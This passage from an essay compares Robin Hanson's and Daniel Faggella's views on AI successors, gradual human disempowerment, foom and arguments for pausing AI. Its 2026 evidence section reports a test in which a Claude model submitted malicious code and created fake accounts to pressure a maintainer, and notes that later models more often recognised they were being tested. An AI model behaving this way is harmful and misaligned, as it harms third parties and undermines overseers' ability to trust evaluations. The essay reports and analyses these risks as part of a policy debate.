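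The wage argument still applies to trained AIs, because people can copy them as easily as they can copy ems, but the prediction about which people get copied does not. A trained AI learns from the writing of millions of people and isn't a continuation of any one of them, so it fits Hanson's idea of cultural descent better than the ordinary idea of a descendant. The case for consciousness is also weaker. Someone who believes that experience depends on how a brain processes signals has reason to think that an accurate em would be conscious, but a trained AI could talk like a person while processing information very differently.

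There is no clear sign that Hanson and Faggella discussed ems. The Trajectory's notes for *A Successor Must be Adaptive* mention *The Age of Em* only to identify Hanson as its author. Ems are still useful for comparing the two men's standards for a successor.

### Will it last, and is it worthy?

The interview's title implies that Hanson's test for a successor is whether it lasts. Faggella instead asks whether it is conscious and whether it extends potentia, the powers by which living things persist and act. The tests overlap because a mind with greater powers often has a better chance of surviving. But a lineage can also adapt by losing powers. Tapeworms have no gut and thrive because their hosts digest food for them. An AI lineage might likewise lose its curiosity if a narrow skill led to more copies of it, which would make it less worthy by Faggella's test even though it passed Hanson's.

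They differ more over consciousness. Katja Grace, the AI researcher who worried about profit-seeking AIs, told Hanson that a process with no experience, just trying to make a number go up, would be bad. Hanson, in Lantz's paraphrase, thought there was little to say about consciousness because nobody will ever see physical proof of it. He suggested that developers could cheaply add an "experience" module to every AI, and guessed that customers would pay at least 5% more for assistants, drivers or cooks that had experiences. Grace suspected that people might prefer the ones without. Leaving the matter to the market has another problem. If nobody can verify experience, customers can pay only for signs of it, and a convincing imitation will sell just as well.

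Hanson wants more than survival. He told Info-Tech Research Group that he hopes for a much larger civilization of lives about as content or meaningful as most human lives have been. He told Mowshowitz that vast uniformity with no complexity would disappoint him. These standards for a good successor are much less demanding than Faggella's. A large em civilization could meet them even if its members worked long hours for subsistence wages, as long as they found their lives worth living. Faggella would still ask what such a civilization was becoming, because he requires continued development.

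Hanson's theory of the sacred, the subject of "Explain the Sacred", can help examine Faggella's ideal. In *Beware Sacred Cows*, Hanson writes that people idealize sacred things, set them apart from everyday life, refuse to trade any amount of them for ordinary goods, and think they should feel them instead of calculating about them. In polls he cites, people ranked family and friends, sex and birth, nature, and education as more sacred than religion. In *We See The Sacred From Afar, To See It The Same*, Hanson (2023) lists 68 reported correlates of sacredness. He traces most of them to group bonding, an idea he takes from the sociologist Émile Durkheim, and to the habit of viewing sacred things from a distance.

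Faggella's "torch of life" fits much of this description. It is larger than any individual, hard to measure, and supposed to unite people behind a cause. Hanson says that many of his most powerful insights came from analysing sacred things as if they were mundane. Here that would mean asking about trade-offs, such as whether Faggella would accept a successor that was probably conscious and likely to last a billion years over one that was certainly conscious and likely to last a thousand. If consciousness is an absolute requirement, he has to refuse, which seems to give up a lot. But the analysis doesn't show that consciousness is unimportant, because a person can weigh the trade-off and still conclude that a civilization without experience is worth nothing, however long it lasts. Hanson also allows that the unity people gain from sacred things may be worth the biases those things cause.

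### Competition without people

Survival alone doesn't make a successor good. Hanson usually replies that people who ignore reproduction will have less influence on the future, because tendencies like theirs will become rarer. But someone may reasonably keep their values and accept having less influence, as Hanson acknowledges in *On Evolved Values*. When Mowshowitz asked him how badly AIs would have to turn out before he wished nobody had built them, Hanson answered that he would have to prefer humanity living some number of years longer and then going extinct. He admitted that he found such judgements very hard to make.

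The competition that Hanson hopes will keep AI cultures healthy may also push people aside. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that this could happen without any AI revolting. Companies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AIs take over these roles, institutions that still make room for people become less competitive, and people lose the leverage that kept institutions responsive. A reader of *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* asked why anyone would want more adaptive AI cultures when the obvious adaptation was to cut humans out.

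Hanson expects new forms of life to displace old ones, as farmers displaced foragers and industrial societies displaced farmers. He told Info-Tech Research Group that when this happens, older people should join the new world as best they can. His precedents are least reassuring about the people who would live through the change. A farmer's child could join the industrial world by taking a factory job, but human children can't become trained AIs. In the world of *The Age of Em*, only a few people would have copies that employers wanted.

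Critics of successionism in 2026 went further and rejected the demand that humanity justify its place. On their view, people may protect their own lineage simply because it is theirs, even if someone claims to have proved that another kind of mind would be better. They also distrust reducing value to one quantity, such as complexity, because maximizing it may produce something nobody wants. They see potentia as a new word that avoids this problem. Defenders of Faggella replied that potentia was never meant as a quantity to maximize, and that questioning human control doesn't commit anyone to handing power to AIs. Others pointed out that if people need no justification for pursuing their own goals, AI developers don't need one either, and nor would the AIs. The NonZero Newsletter (2026) lists "Will AI have any use for us?" among the topics that Wright and Faggella discussed that January. Hanson's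 evolutionary argument suggests that the answer would depend on whether keeping people around helped AIs compete.

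## Third future: governments pause or tightly control AI

Governments could try to stop AIs from pushing people aside by pausing AI development or closely controlling what companies may build. Hanson has argued for years against acting early. He and Faggella discussed the subject on 18 August 2023 in "Intensive vs. Laissez-Faire Approaches to AI Governance", an episode of The AI in Business Podcast (2023). According to the episode's description, Hanson spoke about ethical concerns for the human species as AGI develops, and how the forces driving that development must balance them. His position isn't clear from the description, but he took the laissez-faire side elsewhere that year. Reason (2023) quotes an article from its May issue in which he accepted that future AIs might fail in new ways and need new controls, but saw no point in designing those controls before anyone knew much about the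 failures. He concluded that "now is not the time to regulate" AI.

The Trajectory's notes for the 2025 interview contain no mention of a pause. Hanson made his case in other interviews and in blog posts between 2019 and 2026, and some parts of it have held up better than others.

### Foom and the gradualist reply

The best-known reason to act before anything has gone wrong is "foom", in which one AI system suddenly improves itself until it overpowers everyone else. Yudkowsky argued for this scenario in a long debate with Hanson on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared. If a weak and unnoticed machine could take over the world in a weekend, the outcome would depend on its goals, and people would have to settle those beforehand. Hanson agrees that foom would justify such preparation, but he told Info-Tech Research Group in 2026 that he was still sceptical of foom and expected gradual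 changes that people could adapt to.

His doubt starts from the history of innovation. In a 2023 interview with Richard Hanania, *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, Hanson said that a single innovation usually makes a modest difference to one region or industry, and that any one organization is a small part of the world. For foom to happen, a little-noticed venture would have to outgrow everyone else before they could respond. In the version that worries people, the AI's priorities would also change radically in that short time.

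Hanson calls progress "lumpy" if it comes in a few large jumps. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in September 2019, he offered some evidence that progress usually isn't lumpy. The most-cited research papers account for a fairly small share of all citations, and this pattern holds in every field. The best locomotives since about 1800 also improved fairly smoothly, with the biggest jumps making up a small fraction of the total gain. Citations are a doubtful guide to AI progress because they measure how often researchers refer to an idea, not how much it lets a machine do. Locomotives are a closer comparison, but they can't design their successors, as AI might.

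Hanson answers that firms can improve themselves, but do so slowly. He told Hanania that an ordinary corporation is a kind of superintelligence, since it can do far more than any one person, yet no corporation has taken over the world. People also use software to improve software wherever it's worthwhile, so present growth rates already include that feedback. Hanania asked why a much smarter mind wouldn't improve much faster than people do, just as people improve faster than chimpanzees. Hanson replied that companies already differ in how smart they are, and that an investor who bought shares in the smartest ones wouldn't beat the market. This is weak evidence about a mind far outside the range of existing companies, all of which depend on human brains.

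History contains some very large jumps, but Hanson denies that the next one would be confined to a single machine. He told Info-Tech Research Group that perhaps 10% of early humans belonged to the group that took off as *Homo sapiens*, and that when farming reached a new area, about half the farmers were locals who had switched to it. Both groups were much broader than one laboratory's AI, though the first still left out about 90% of early humans.

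Hanson also counts on rivals to restrain any one AI. Yudkowsky has worried that a powerful AI told to make an exact copy of a strawberry might destroy the world. Hanson told Hanania that this assumes an AI without equals. If there were a million such AIs, each would have to make its strawberry without angering the rest. He made a related argument about property to Info-Tech Research Group. Most people don't care about most retirees, but they don't kill them and take their savings, partly because everyone would wonder who was next. AIs that shared law, finance and government with people would have the same reason to leave people alone. However, AIs could easily tell humans from themselves, so they might expect the killing to stop with humans.

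### The argument for waiting

Hanson sees little reason to hurry if there is no foom. He told AI Impacts in 2019 that people who wait will know more about the problem and have more resources to address it. He expected problems to become visible before it was too late, and thought that useful work on them usually starts from concrete designs. He gave the example of people in the year 1000 trying to prepare for nuclear war or social media addiction. He also worried that too many early alarms would lead the public to ignore a later, justified one.

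This argument depends on how soon AI will arrive and how suddenly. If human-level AI is on average 200 years away and will come in one jump that nobody can foresee, the chance that it comes next year is about 0.5%, which Hanson agreed would be high enough to justify preparing now. If progress is smooth and researchers can tell that they are only halfway, the chance is far lower. In 2019 he thought AI was probably at least a century away.

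Many other people now expect it much sooner. Rob Wiblin recalls in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that forecasts were getting longer until opinion abruptly reversed that year. Hanson told Info-Tech Research Group that bursts of excitement about AI have come roughly every 30 years for over a century. He doesn't expect this one to be the last, although he accepts that any of them could be. But the year 1000 is a poor comparison for 2026, because researchers now have capable AI systems to test, while nobody then had a nuclear weapon to examine. So Hanson's preference for working on concrete designs has become a reason to do more safety work.

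Even gradual change may come too quickly for governments to negotiate a treaty in time. In a 2023 post that *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes and disputes, Hanson predicted that sometime in the next few centuries the world economy would go through a roughly decade-long transition, after which it might double every few months. Governments often take more than a decade to agree on a treaty.

Hanson told Info-Tech Research Group that regulation has worked best when something specific had repeatedly gone wrong, such as drugs killing people, because regulators could then see whether the problem was shrinking. He said AI was mostly not causing problems yet. But he would set up insurance against losing one's job to robots as soon as possible, and he has since accepted using legal liability to modestly deter the worst scenarios.

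### What critics dispute

In a 2023 Quillette article about which AI fears are reasonable, Hanson wrote that the organizations that make AIs and the customers who use them roughly choose the values implicit in what AIs do. Readers debated this under the post *What are reasonable AI fears* on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI risk. One thought this was the main point of disagreement, and agreed with Yudkowsky that nobody can do this with current technology. Another replied that people had clearly chosen GPT-4's values, roughly speaking, since it behaved much better than the raw model reportedly did before its developers trained it on human feedback. That reader admitted that the good behaviour could be deception, but thought this unlikely.

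Both readers may have been partly right. Training can make a model behave well in ordinary use without determining what it will do in situations the training did not cover. Hanson has argued that owners who heavily test and monitor a profitable AI would probably notice if its values changed radically. That is reassuring only if the tests resemble the situations in which the AI might misbehave.

The two sides also disagree about what to compare AI with. *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk* quotes a post in which Hanson (2022) likened fears of AI to fears of admitting too many foreigners or letting young people question too many traditions. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *I don't get it, seriously I do not understand*, reasoned that people have predicted harm from hundreds or thousands of technologies and have nearly always exaggerated, so predictions of AI catastrophe are probably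 wrong too. Another commenter replied that the conclusion depends entirely on which trends one extrapolates.

Hanson replied to this kind of objection in a mid-2026 post, *this time is always different*, arguing that most big changes were unprecedented in some respect, so AI's novelty alone doesn't set it apart. This is right about novelty in general, but some novelties matter more than others, and no earlier technology could have replaced people in every role. The historical record also can't include a technology that wiped out humanity, because no one would have survived to record it.

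### What a pause would require

In the same post, Hanson argued that people have often blocked big changes in some regions, and that those regions have on average done badly as a result. He said he had never seen a committee hold back a change until it looked good and then let it through, and that committees have typically blocked changes indefinitely. He added that people would learn little during a pause, because most of what they know about AI comes from experience with it.

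Hanson's usual example is nuclear power. A reader of *this time is always different* pointed out that the United States has 94 working reactors and China 63. Hanson replied that the potential had been vastly larger. Another reader noted that when one region blocks a technology, other regions go ahead with it, and the first region can see what it is missing. A global pause would leave no region for comparison. The regional cases are therefore weak evidence about how much harm a global pause would do, but a mistaken global pause would also be harder to recognize.

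One recent case is evidence against Hanson's claim about committees. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to withdraw its two most advanced models. They were available again on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). But the department blocked only the use of finished models, which takes far less power than stopping everyone worldwide from training new ones.

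Hanson calls the powers needed for a global pause "scary huge". Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, reports a similar objection. When the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks called for a pause that November, the entrepreneur Max Hodak said a ban on training would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state". The amount of surveillance needed would depend on what the ban covered. The largest training runs need huge data centres, which inspectors could find and monitor. If training came to need less computing power, inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller computers.

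Hanson fears that such powers would last. He told Info-Tech Research Group that his biggest worry is a stable world system that is competent enough to enforce strong rules everywhere and then blocks further growth. In 2021 he criticized the "long reflection", a proposal that humanity spend a long period working out its values before doing anything irreversible. He argued that preventing change for so long would change society enormously, including people's attitudes to change. A critic in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* answered that most of human history was extremely static compared with the period since the Industrial Revolution, so people seem well adapted to a static society.

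Hanson's theory of cultural drift also suggests that if a world government's norms went bad, it would have no rivals to replace it and might decay. This danger differs from permanent control because a government that decayed far enough could no longer enforce a ban.

In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) argues that people worry too much about being unable to restart AI development after a pause. She compares them to someone on fire who won't let her put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. If AI is so valuable, she argues, people probably won't forget about it. By contrast, wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that investment drives much of the present progress, so a pause would break its momentum and probably cause an AI winter, a long slump in funding and interest. But wolajacy also expects better hardware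 to keep advancing AI in the long run, which suggests a long delay more than a permanent end.

### How much the estimate of risk matters

In 2023 Hanson put the probability that a fast AI takeoff ends the world at less than 1%, according to Hanania. That estimate doesn't cover slower routes, by which Hanson thinks AIs will likely dominate the world eventually. In his mid-2026 post, he wrote that AI descendants might kill their ancestors but that this was "hardly something to expect". He told a reader that expecting an event means giving it more than a 50% chance, so the post is compatible with both his old estimate and a much higher one.

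If a pause removed a tenth of the risk of human extinction, it would lower a 1% risk by 0.1 percentage points and a 20% risk by 2 points. With 8 billion people alive, that means 8 million fewer expected deaths in the first case and 160 million in the second. Even at a 1% risk, an effective pause would be well worth having if it had no downsides.

Hanson's case therefore depends on the harm a pause could do as well as on the low risk from AI. Suppose a pause removed a tenth of that risk but had a 0.5% chance of leading to something equally bad, such as a permanent world tyranny. It would then do more good than harm only if the risk from AI was above 5%, so it would help if the risk was 20% but not if it was 1%. If Hanson is right that people would learn almost nothing during a pause, it might remove much less than a tenth of the risk, which would strengthen his case.

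### The evidence from 2026

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), by the independent evaluator METR, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. This weakens Hanson's argument that AI will improve itself as slowly as corporations do. But outsiders could measure the acceleration as it happened, and a doubled pace is far from a takeover in a weekend, so the evidence still fits gradual change better than foom. The acceleration weakens the argument for waiting more, because faster progress leaves less time between the first visible problem and the last chance to respond.

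*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) describes a July test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The test ran with internet access on and safeguards against cyberattacks off, and the institute reported no resulting harm. The incident supports Hanson's expectation that problems will be visible before they become catastrophic. It is also the kind of concrete failure he thinks regulators should wait for, so by his own standard it strengthens the case for some regulation.

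The incident also weakens a comparison Hanson made in 2023, when he told Hanania that people given an assignment at work know there are boundaries and typically stay within them. When the institute replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often after being told that its target was a real, unrelated person. Yet when researchers asked it separately, it often described attacking as harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also more often described their situation as a test, which makes it harder to know how they would behave outside one.

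*Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, October 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. This supports Hanson's view that there is little danger yet, but that reason will stop applying as capabilities grow. METR was also not confident that the assessment's methods would detect a higher risk. That is a problem for anyone who expects to notice danger in advance, or who trusts owners to notice when an AI's values change.

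The evidence on voluntary restraint is more favourable to Hanson. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, modelled the delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. A delay by one company does little to postpone them if its smaller-scale research and its competitors carry on. Supporters of a pause could conclude that governments need to bind every company at once, but this would require the powers that Hanson fears.

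### Does cultural drift make AI urgent?

Hanson thinks AI might end cultural drift, which could be a reason to want AI soon. In his February 2026 post *AI is Acceleration*, he argues that most worries about AI are worries about the future, and that AI might only make that future arrive sooner. For example, he expects wages to fall back to subsistence eventually even without AI, once people find ways to make the population grow faster.

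His last example is cultural drift. He expects love, friendship, parenting and government to eventually become adaptive again, probably because large capitalist organizations will constrain them more. Strong selection among AIs that work for subsistence wages could speed this up.

This is a reason to oppose a very long delay, but hardly a short one. If world population peaks around 2080, as the United Nations projects, a five-year pause starting now would take less than a tenth of the time until the peak. A ban lasting several generations would be more serious, because a shrinking economy might no longer be able to develop AI when the ban ended. There is also less time to spare if Hanson is right that the present burst of AI progress is not the last, since another burst 30 years from now would come only about 25 years before the peak.

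Tight control could trouble Hanson more than a short pause, because permanent controls could rule out competition among AI cultures, which a pause would only postpone. He told Info-Tech Research Group that people might love AIs enough to rescue them from capitalism, or fear them enough to stop them from developing their own cultures. Either would prevent competition from selecting among AI cultures.

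The theory of drift also gives Hanson a reason for caution, since cultures find it harder to stay adaptive when their environment changes fast, and AI would probably speed up that change. He told Info-Tech Research Group that he was not that eager for faster change and cared more about making change reliable. In *this time is always different* he agreed that the world is going bad because of too many big cultural changes, though he doubted that people could slow change much overall and saw little reason to block a few changes at random. But if AI would speed up most other changes, as he argues, blocking it would not be a random choice.
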